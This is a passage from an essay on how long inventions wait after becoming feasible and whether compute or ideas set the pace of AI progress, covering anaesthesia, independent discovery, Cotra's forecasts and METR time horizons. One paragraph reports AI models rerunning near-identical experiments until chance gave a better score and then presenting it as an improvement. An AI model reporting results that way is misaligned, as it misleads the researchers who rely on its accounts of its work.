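Nitrous oxide did have a hidden requirement, which was better equipment. Davy worked with Thomas Beddoes, a physician who hoped to treat lung disease with gases, and their equipment was made of silk, wood and leather. Wright (2015), in *What If Beddoes & Davy Had Attempted Surgical Anesthesia In 1799?*, judges that it would not have stood up to daily use in surgery. Nobody could buy the gas in portable cylinders until 1870, according to *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, a medical lecture on anaesthesia, so surgeons would have had to operate where somebody could make it. The gas was also weaker than ether. When the dentist Horace Wells demonstrated it at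 Massachusetts General Hospital in 1845, the patient groaned and the audience jeered, though the patient later said it hadn't hurt.

Ether needed no cylinders, because it is a liquid that evaporates easily. William Morton used a special inhaler for his famous demonstration in 1846, according to the magazine Distillations, but people had already inhaled ether without one. Invention & Technology's *How Nobody Invented Anesthesia* describes the "ether frolics" held by fashionable young Americans. A lecturer would bring a bag of ether to the party, or the guests could get some from a doctor or a chemist's shop. Guests sometimes bruised themselves or broke bones without feeling it until long afterwards. So anyone at those parties had access to the drug, a way to inhale it and evidence that it stopped pain.

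*Gastroenterological surgery in Japan*, a review by Japanese surgeons, recounts that the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū had already begun operating under general anaesthesia in 1804, using a drug he had developed from Chinese herbal medicine. In his first such operation, he removed a breast cancer. Because he used a different drug, his work doesn't show when ether became feasible, but he didn't need the science or equipment of the 1840s.

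Western doctors mainly lacked the belief that anaesthesia was possible. Wright reports that most people in Britain thought pain could not be reliably banished. Beddoes was a physician at a time when surgeons were still tradesmen, and he did not see surgery as the answer to medical problems. Davy thought that heavy bleeding would stop nitrous oxide from working, and he cared more about chemistry. Political opponents had also ridiculed their experiments. Some patients killed themselves to avoid an operation, so in Bresnahan's model of the inventor's expected profit, the value of the invention was enormous, but people thought its probability of success was close to zero.

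Wright cautions that patients would still have bled and caught infections, and that a few public failures in 1800 might have discredited the idea for years. This is a good reason to doubt that anaesthesia would have spread quickly, but not to doubt that a surgeon could have used it then.

When people did start using ether, several did so at nearly the same time. William Clarke, a medical student, gave it to a patient for a tooth extraction in January 1842, and Crawford Long first operated with it that March. Wells tried nitrous oxide in 1844, and Morton demonstrated ether in 1846. Morton knew about Wells's attempt, but Clarke and Long seem to have had the idea separately. Anaesthesia had by then been possible for about forty years, and Mokyr thinks longer, so a cluster like this doesn't show that an invention has only just become possible.

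Something may have changed in the 1840s to draw people to the problem, and dentistry is a good candidate. Wells and Morton were both dentists, and Clarke's patient was having a tooth out. Morton is said to have tried ether when he was about to lose a well-paid job because the patient feared the pain. People can put off dental work more easily than an amputation, so a dentist had more to gain from painless treatment than a surgeon did. If dentistry was the reason, profit helped determine when anesthesia arrived, decades after the inputs and basic knowledge were available.

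### How often someone else was close behind

The number of people working on an invention affects how long it waits. If several were close, losing any one of them would have delayed it only slightly. Potter's 2025 study looked for other inventors behind each of the 190 inventions on his list. He counted a written description only if it included a mechanism that might have worked, and a failed attempt only if its basic approach was sound. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor qualified, although nobody could have built it with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out people who had copied each other. Thomas Hancock, for example, started work on vulcanised rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

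Of the 190 inventions, 105 had some kind of parallel effort, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his in the United States.

The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several studies of papers and patents in *How common is independent discovery?* and found much lower rates for ordinary work.

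| What researchers counted | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|
| Potter's 190 inventions, any parallel effort | 55% |
| Potter's 190 inventions, successes or near-successes | 38% |
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 survey | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, formal disputes over who was first, 1998–2014 | 0.02% |
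| US patents, reinvented over a later decade | Up to about 8% |

Some of these figures rest on rough arithmetic. In the 1966 survey, 1.2 per cent of scientists said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumed they were halfway through on average, so he doubled the figure to 2.4 per cent. For the last row, about 14 per cent of patents later led examiners to reject somebody else's application as not new. At most 57 per cent of such rejections were serious enough to sink an application, which brings the figure down to about 8 per cent. Some of those applicants may also have been copying.

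Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as a duplicate. Potter counted Carl Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 alongside Charles Parsons's of 1884, though they were different types. A patent office would probably have treated them as two inventions. He also counted efforts that were decades apart, such as the electric telegraph proposed in 1804 and the one Samuel Morse began in 1832. A longer period gives more people time to try. If someone else has a chance p of making the invention in any year, the chance that somebody does so within n years is

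1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2.5 per cent, this comes to 12 per cent over five years and 53 per cent over thirty. So the low rates for ordinary science and Potter's 55 per cent could reflect similar values of p, measured over periods of different lengths.

The length of the window explains less about the 72 successes and near-successes, many of which came within a few years of each other. Importance probably matters more for these. In studies of protein structure, the most popular group of proteins attracts almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If a major invention has a 10 per cent chance each year of being made by someone else, the chance over five years is 41 per cent, close to Potter's 38 per cent. Clancy uses 10 per cent only as an illustration, so the calculation shows that importance could explain the gap, but not how much of it importance does explain.

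Selection bias must account for some of it too. Historians search for forerunners of the telephone but not of forgotten patents. Bell's company and Western Union also spent millions of dollars fighting over who had invented the telephone, so their lawyers had a strong reason to look for earlier inventors. Potter admits that a similar study of minor inventions would be hard because people mostly don't write about them. The same bias affects mathematics. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) finds simultaneous discovery behind several famous theorems, but we know less about who else proved the obscure ones.

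Clancy concludes that someone else would probably have found the most important ideas if their discoverers had not, but that this is less likely for the details. If the chance of someone else making a discovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years. At 10 per cent a year, that falls to 12 per cent. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Anaesthesia suggests that valuable ideas may also be neglected because people think they are impossible. Everyone could see that painless surgery would be valuable, but few people worked on it because they thought it couldn't be done.

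Many well-funded teams are working on advanced AI, so one team's failure would probably not delay it much. But if advanced AI needs an idea that looks unimportant today, that idea could go undeveloped for a long time, even with thousands of people working on AI.

Potter's two studies also don't quite fit Crawford's model of invention. Crawford expects more inventors, money and demand to shorten waits and, in the extreme, to lead several people to invent the same thing at once. Waits did shorten after 1900, but Potter found no clear change in how often inventions had several inventors, and the share in which several people succeeded may even have fallen. Perhaps news travelled faster, so people gave up sooner when a rival succeeded. Or perhaps waits shortened partly because the inventions relied on newer parts, such as batteries and transistors.

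### When scientists lost touch

Wars and closed borders can act as a rough experiment in what would have happened without a particular discovery, because they stop people on one side from learning what the other side has found. Inventors who read the same journals can't show this, because they learn of the same discoveries.

During the First World War, scientists received journals from enemy countries more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares the titles of papers to measure how similar the two sides' research was. Before the war, an American paper was about as similar to the closest German and Austrian papers as to the closest American ones. The two sides' papers then became less similar every year until the war ended.

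Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad also did worse than those who had relied on leading research from home. They published less in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The drop was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. This counts against the idea that someone else is always close to making the same important discovery, since the best foreign work should then have been the easiest to replace. But a war also changes what scientists work on, and it lasts only a few years, so the results show that replacements didn't come at once but not whether they would have come in ten or twenty years.

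The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for much longer. Clancy draws on a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran of what happened when they could suddenly work together. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Americans began citing Soviet papers much more after the isolation ended, but the total number of American papers and how often they were cited changed little.

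Americans may have already found the most important Soviet results for themselves, or those results may have reached America anyway. Cook's theorem, a founding result about which computing problems are hard, supports the first explanation. It is one of Whitty's simultaneous discoveries, found in the early 1970s by Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow. But a single famous theorem is unreliable evidence, because famous results aren't a representative sample. Clancy suggests a better test, which is to count how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country had an American equivalent.

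Because Japan was isolated, it provides a small test of how much the timing of an invention can vary between societies. Hanaoka was operating under anaesthesia there 38 years before Long did in the United States, so a forecaster who knew about only one of the two societies could have been wrong about the other by that much.

### Inventions missing from the list

Potter's list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made. It cannot include inventions that are possible but still unmade, and leaving them out makes the average wait look shorter than it is.

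Studying only the inventions that have already been made can greatly understate how long inventions wait. Suppose 100 inventions all become feasible in the same year, and each then has a 2 per cent chance of being made in any year. Their true average wait is 50 years. After the first 50 years, inventors will have made about 64 of them, with an average wait of about 21 years. Someone who studied only those 64 would estimate the average wait at less than half its true length.

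Randomised clinical trials could be an example of this. Tabarrok thinks they were invented much later than they could have been. In a 2010 post quoted by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs such trials, he imagined Aristotle or one of his students championing the method. If that was possible, the method could have been invented over two thousand years before 1900, but a list of great inventions drawn up in that year would have left it out.

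Starting in 1800 also excludes some very long waits, including those for the flying shuttle and the hourglass. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* points out that craftsmen could blow glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. This omission matters less for forecasting modern technology, since there are far more inventors now than in 1300.

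A working version of an invention can also appear soon after it becomes possible, and a useful version only much later. Asterisk gives three possible dates for the light-emitting diode. Oleg Losev made one that worked in 1927, American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays in 1968. Anyone measuring the wait has to use the same version for the start and end dates. Starting the clock when Losev's device became possible and stopping it when shops could sell displays would be a mistake, because a practical display needed other things that came later. A short wait for Losev's device also wouldn't show that useful products follow quickly. Potter's figures therefore don't show how long AI would take to change the economy after the first capable system.

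### Dating the last requirement

Even if all these problems are minor and most inventions do follow within ten years of their last requirement, a forecaster still needs to know when that requirement will be met. Lilienfeld described his transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs applied to patent a working one in 1948. Someone in 1926 who knew Potter's results could have predicted that a transistor would soon follow good enough materials, but those results would not have helped them predict when the materials would be available.

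The uncertainty about the requirement usually swamps the uncertainty about the wait. If a forecaster's typical error is 30 years for the date of the last requirement and 10 years for the wait after it, and the two errors are unrelated, the typical error for the invention is

√(30² + 10²) ≈ 32 years

Knowing the wait exactly would reduce this only to 30. Halving the error for the requirement would reduce it to 18.

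A compute-threshold forecaster can answer this, because people can measure and project the growth of compute. If compute is the last thing that transformative AI needs, Potter's short waits support the method. But if the last requirement is an idea, we can infer from them only that AI will arrive soon after somebody has it. Potter's headline figures fit both possibilities equally well, so we can't use them to decide between the first two views of invention.

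The figures are more useful against the claim that nothing is missing. If a team could have built human-level AI in five years with the computers of the 1970s, AI has already waited longer than about 90 per cent of Potter's inventions did. A wait that long is possible, since anaesthesia had one too, but a five-year project in the 1970s would much more likely have failed because something was missing.

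### A study that could settle it

A better study would start with inventions people wanted, whether or not anyone managed to build them. Old lists of unsolved problems would make good samples. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam published about fifty "useful and entertaining" problems, and the twenty-third was to build a carriage that its passengers could drive without horses. Prize competitions and patents for devices that never worked could supply many more. Researchers would follow every item to the present and include the unsolved ones by using survival analysis, the method used in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end.

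The people who date an invention's requirements should not know when the invention appeared. That is nearly impossible for a historian of the telephone, but a language model trained only on texts from before 1870 could not draw on later accounts of the telephone. Researchers could ask it what obstacles remained to sending speech along a wire, then repeat the question with models trained on texts up to 1850 and 1860. The answers would contain the mistakes of the period, which is an advantage because forecasts made today also contain the mistakes of their time. For some inventions, engineers could also build replicas with period tools, as with Drais's running machine.

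Researchers would then record, for every year, the price and quality of the main inputs, what was known, how many people were working on the problem and how much money a solution would have made. Crawford has suggested treating invention as a random process and fitting its parameters to data, and these records would make that possible. If the yearly chance of invention jumped when an input became good enough, and hardly changed with anything else, the history would support compute-threshold forecasts. If the chance stayed low for decades after the inputs were ready and jumped after a discovery, forecasters should give much wider ranges. If it rose mainly with the expected profit, forecasters should watch what companies are spending.

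## Whether computing power or ideas set the pace of AI

AI's history offers some of what that better study would need. Researchers can trace the price of computing power, AI's main input, back to the 1940s. The field's ideas appeared in dated papers, and forecasters wrote down their assumptions before anyone knew the outcome.

### What deep learning needed

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple units connected by numbers. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to make the network better at its task, which for a language model is mostly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many of the ideas are old, as MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* recounts.

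In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that word statistics could help predict the next word of an English text, and he defined a measure of how good such predictions are. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 was an artificial neuron that learned from examples. By 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers, which are hard to train because training requires working out how much each number in the early layers contributed to an error at the end. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error, one layer at a time. Researchers discovered early versions of it several times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed using a neural network to predict the next word.

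| Requirement | Type | When met |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text from word statistics | Complementary knowledge | 1948 |
| Artificial neuron that learns | Complementary knowledge | 1957 |
| Backpropagation | Complementary knowledge | In general use by the mid-1980s |
| Cheap, programmable graphics chips | Enabling input | Late 2000s |
| ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs | Enabling input | 2009 |
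| Transformer | Complementary knowledge | 2017 |
| Affordable compute for GPT-4 | Enabling input | Perhaps 2020 |

AlexNet, an image-recognition network, brought several of these together in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto in about a week, on two graphics cards meant for video games, and it won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Unlike Elman's kind of network, which had to read a text one word at a time, a transformer in training processes all the words of a passage at once, so developers can spread the work over many more chips.

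The table lists more pieces of knowledge than inputs, and one of the ideas came as late as 2017. MIT FutureTech still argues that compute was the binding constraint for most of the past 70 years, because faster machines would have led to the other requirements being met sooner. Good results would have shown researchers which ideas to pursue. The text used to train language models exists largely because millions of people could afford computers and used them to write on the internet. This argument isn't only hindsight, since Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr were already complaining in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small.

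### What a modern model would have cost

MIT FutureTech asks what Shannon would have paid for the roughly 10^26 FLOP that go into a model like Claude Opus if he had already had today's methods and data. ENIAC ran at about 500 FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP over its nine-year life. Shannon would have needed about 700 trillion ENIACs, each costing about $12 million in today's money, including electricity.

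| Year | Hardware | Cost of 10^26 FLOP, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 chips | $105 million |

Compute became about 700 billion times cheaper in the first 66 years and only 114 times cheaper in the next 14. (The post gives the first figure in trillions, but the costs it lists work out to billions.) If the price fell steadily up to 2012, the same training run would have cost more than $500 trillion in 1986, around the time backpropagation came into general use. That is several times the world's current annual output, so nobody could have built Claude then, even if they had known how.

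The case is weaker for 2012, when the hardware was no longer impossible to obtain, only very expensive. A rich government could have paid $12 billion, but that figure spreads the cost of each Titan over seven years of use, so it understates the cost of training quickly. Finishing in three months would have taken about 1,900 Titans, at $180 billion up front. That is on the scale of the Apollo programme, which is what Moravec had in mind in 1974.

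AlexNet needed far less, about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory, reached a trillion operations a second at the end of 1996. Running at a quarter of that speed, it could in principle have trained AlexNet in a little over three weeks. Backpropagation was standard by then, but ImageNet and several of the techniques that made AlexNet work did not exist yet, and no one had a good reason to train a neural network for three weeks on the world's fastest computer.

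### When GPT-4 became possible

Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as their example of a technology that came soon after its prerequisites. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train it only became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They don't show the calculation, but we can check it roughly using MIT FutureTech's costs. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the amount in the table above. If the price of compute fell at a steady rate between 2012 and 2026, that training would have cost the amounts below.

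| Year | Approximate cost of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.4 billion |
| 2015 | $870 million |
| 2017 | $440 million |
| 2020 | $160 million |
| 2022 | $80 million |

The two-year wait assumes a developer with about $160 million to spend. A developer with $1 billion could have afforded the compute by 2014 or 2015, which makes the wait seven or eight years, while a budget of $80 million leaves no wait. Every tenfold increase in the budget moves the feasibility date nearly seven years earlier. Barnett and colleagues may have been thinking of how many chips Nvidia had made, which would rule out the earliest dates, but the feasibility date would still depend on what share of the world's chips we assume one developer could have bought.

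Google could have afforded to spend $440 million on compute in 2017, the year its researchers published the transformer. But the purchase would have been reckless, because nobody had yet measured how a transformer's performance improves with size. OpenAI published the first well-known formulas for this only in 2020. Developers trained bigger models in stages, and each success justified paying for the next. So it is reasonable to claim that GPT-4 came two years after its compute became affordable, but the 2020 date assumes a budget that companies were willing to spend only because of what they had recently learned.

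### Ideas that needed cheap failures

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern suggests that limits on compute and knowledge reinforced each other. With the right techniques, researchers could have given impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years before AlexNet. But they could find those techniques only by running many failed experiments, and nobody would give them a supercomputer for that. Progress had to wait until the experiments were cheap enough for researchers with almost no funding.

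Competition for funding made the wait longer. On a small computer, a researcher gets better results by building in expert knowledge by hand than by letting a network learn from data. The methods that gain most from more compute therefore look worst while compute is scarce, and they lose funding to methods with less potential. gwern cites the residual network, which adds shortcuts between layers so that very deep networks can learn, as an example of a neglected idea. It first appeared in the 1980s but had no effect, and researchers reinvented it in 2015.

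If gwern is right, a forecaster should ask when a thousand failures become affordable, which is later than when one success does. Suppose that finding a technique takes a hundred times as much compute as using it. At the rate compute prices fell before 2012, that adds about eleven years. Adding eleven years to the 1996 date for a machine that could train AlexNet gives 2007, which is fairly close to AlexNet's actual date of 2012.

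The hundredfold figure is only an illustration, and the explanation is easier to apply to the past than to the future. gwern says that no performance graph from the 1990s should have persuaded a sceptic. Presumably no graph today should persuade a sceptic about whatever neglected method would look good with a thousand times more compute.

### Scoring the compute forecasts

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2026. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. The report card compared the forecasters' growth rates with Epoch AI's projections and its data for 2020 to 2025.

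Cotra and Davidson predicted fairly accurately how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast the price of compute would fall, which look like the hardest things to predict. Their serious mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. They expected better methods to make compute 1.3 times as effective each year, but the real figure was about 3.0. They also didn't account for developers making training runs longer, which was a smaller mistake.

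Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 implied by Cotra's long-run trends, probably because she expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The compute-threshold formula shows how much each mistake affected the forecast.

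| Growth rates | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Correcting physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Correcting algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Correcting both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. Cotra relied on an image-recognition study that measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet. The study implied a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had not lowered that figure. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements.

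People often suggest that she should have used a range for algorithmic progress instead of a single number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said in 2022 that her model was overconfident for this reason. A range would have helped only if it had extended well beyond her evidence. The studies she cites found that the compute requirement halved every 13 to 36 months, a 1.3- to 1.9-fold reduction each year, and the true rate was well outside that range.

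Crox also reran Davidson's model and got full automation of the economy in about 2030, compared with about 2040 in the original. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which implied a much lower requirement for automating everything. Alexander therefore overstates the effect of growth rates by attributing the whole change to putting in the right ones.

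Nobody can yet check estimates of how much computing power a transformative model requires, because nobody has trained one, but faster growth makes errors in these estimates less important. At 10.7-fold growth a year, crossing the range between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors takes under 13 years, instead of the more than thirty it would take at her long-run rate.

### One wrong number, or the wrong method

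Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but one of its parameters was badly wrong. AI improved mainly because developers built giant data centres, performance rose predictably with effective compute, and the change of approach that Yudkowsky warned about in 2021 has not happened.

Cotra's critics answer that it came in 2024, with reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and developers train it largely by rewarding correct answers. It can get better results by using more compute on each question, which Cotra did not track in her forecast. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, at most half as much as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 was much better at mathematics and programming, whereas a forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have expected it to be worse.

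Alexander accepts that the length of tasks AI could handle began growing faster around 2024, but he considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The timing supports him, though only on why Cotra's date was too late. Epoch AI's researchers had already measured roughly threefold yearly progress in language models by early 2024, so Cotra's number was wrong months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

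On the broader question of whether computing power or ideas set the pace, the critics have a better case than Alexander allows. The forecast went wrong on the parameter that represents ideas, and Yudkowsky had warned that forecasters had no good graph of knowledge. Methods bring a threefold gain each year and physical compute a 3.6-fold gain, so on a logarithmic scale ideas account for nearly half of the growth. Cotra's framework also risks being circular. If anything that makes AI better without more compute counts as algorithmic progress, then reasoning models fit the framework, but so would any new approach, including one it hadn't helped anyone predict.

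### Whether compute produces the ideas

Compute forecasters can answer, as the commenter on Yudkowsky's essay did, that compute itself helps to produce the ideas, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model on that assumption. Let A be the amount by which current methods multiply the value of compute, and E the compute that developers spend on experiments. Then

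dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of methods.

The assumption matters a great deal if growth in compute slows. Suppose physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If methods still improve threefold a year, a trillionfold increase in effective compute takes 16 years instead of 12. If improvement in methods also halves on that scale, to 1.7-fold a year, it takes 23 years.

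Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods and varied the compute. The length of task a model could complete rose as a power of its training compute, with a similar slope in both families. This tests how compute turns into ability once the methods are fixed, but not whether experiments produce the methods. They adopt the latter as a plausible assumption that also simplifies the mathematics. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input. Compute then matters less, unless companies cut hiring at the same time as they cut spending on chips.

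The forecast used OpenAI's projections, in which spending on compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 in the forecast. For AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years.

### What limits progress now

Those forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, most of a working week.

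In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The longest horizon in November was 27 hours, which is not far from her original guess, although METR's newer tasks are harder and the figures aren't strictly comparable.

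The faster pace is hard to reconcile with a model in which compute drives all progress. The length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, so its growth rate has nearly doubled. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too. If the present pace continues, public AI systems will complete tasks that take a person a month by around September 2027, well before 2029, the date the model gives with no slowdown in compute growth.

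Some of the acceleration could come from how progress is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That may have exaggerated progress around 2024, when the best models were passing through that range, but it can't explain rapid growth since then. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves more than twofold.

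The tasks are also easier to grade than most work. METR has added some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Staff judged none of the designs good enough, but the best model was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

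*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is only about a year and a half of progress. Naam also finds that the gap has been widening, which is more troubling for forecasters because it means that ability on real work has been growing more slowly than ability on the benchmark.

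Epoch AI tested directly whether models can supply ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, and told them to invent something better. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and seemed to copy older work. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported it as an improvement.

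Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out. This is a single task, and the result might change with a hundred times as much chip time. But it counts against the simplest version of the compute view, in which anyone with enough hardware soon stumbles on the method.

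AI can speed up research without being able to do a whole project alone. METR studied this effect at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If that is right, labour matters as well as compute, and Whitfill and colleagues' simplifying assumption has already started to fail. However, outsiders can't check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and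 that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration. It tested how well 13 of its models predicted code they had not trained on, scoring their error with a measure derived from the one Shannon published in 1948. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). More compute, better methods and better data would all have this effect, so we can't tell from the results which of them was responsible.

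### Telling the two explanations apart

An AI company could settle much of the dispute by training old designs with new amounts of compute. It would use the methods of 2020, 2023 and 2026 to train models at several sizes, then give them all the same tasks. Alexander's position implies that the older methods can reach the same results with a predictable amount of extra compute, about 27 times as much for methods three years out of date. Yudkowsky's position implies that on some tasks the older methods stop improving, so no affordable amount of compute makes up the difference. At today's prices, a training run the size of GPT-4's costs about $21 million, which a company capable of running this test could easily afford. The company would also have to count the compute that reasoning models use while answering, or the comparison would be unfair to the older designs.

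That would show how much new methods matter, but not where they come from. A slowdown in compute growth would be the most useful event for learning that. MIT FutureTech calculates that if spending on training kept growing at its present rate, it would exceed the world's output by 2040, so growth has to slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress responds to such a change within months, or a little longer. If compute growth halved and yearly algorithmic progress fell from threefold to about 1.7-fold over the next year or two, experiments would be the likely source of new methods. If progress stayed at threefold, the methods would be coming from people, or from AI systems doing their work, and forecasters would need to track the number of researchers as carefully as the number of chips.

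## How much warning past inventions gave

Even if nobody can tell whether compute or ideas set the pace of AI, we might get some warning before transformative AI arrives. A weaker version could come first and earn a lot of money, or people who know the field could correctly forecast the date. Past inventions are evidence about both kinds of warning, although the stories people usually tell about them are an unrepresentative sample.

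### A gradual climb or a threshold

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects heavy investment to make AI's progress gradual. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then half as much money, six months earlier, would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the economy. Its owner would have had six months of enormous profits, and Christiano thinks investors would not miss that chance. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives himself about a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year.

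In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies to Christiano's essay by arguing that 95 per cent of a technology often has much less than 10 per cent of its effect. He says that none of the Wright brothers' prototypes flew just a bit more slowly than the Flyer, and that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its business. He adds that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but don't build spaceships. Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will try to make AI more useful at every step.

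Yudkowsky's other example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron in the pile produces, on average, k neutrons in the next generation, so after n generations there are k^n neutrons for each original one. After 10,000 generations, almost none remain if k is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 for each original neutron if k is 1.001. A 0.2 per cent increase in k can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to cross a similar threshold, perhaps only a month after it was mediocre at improving AI.

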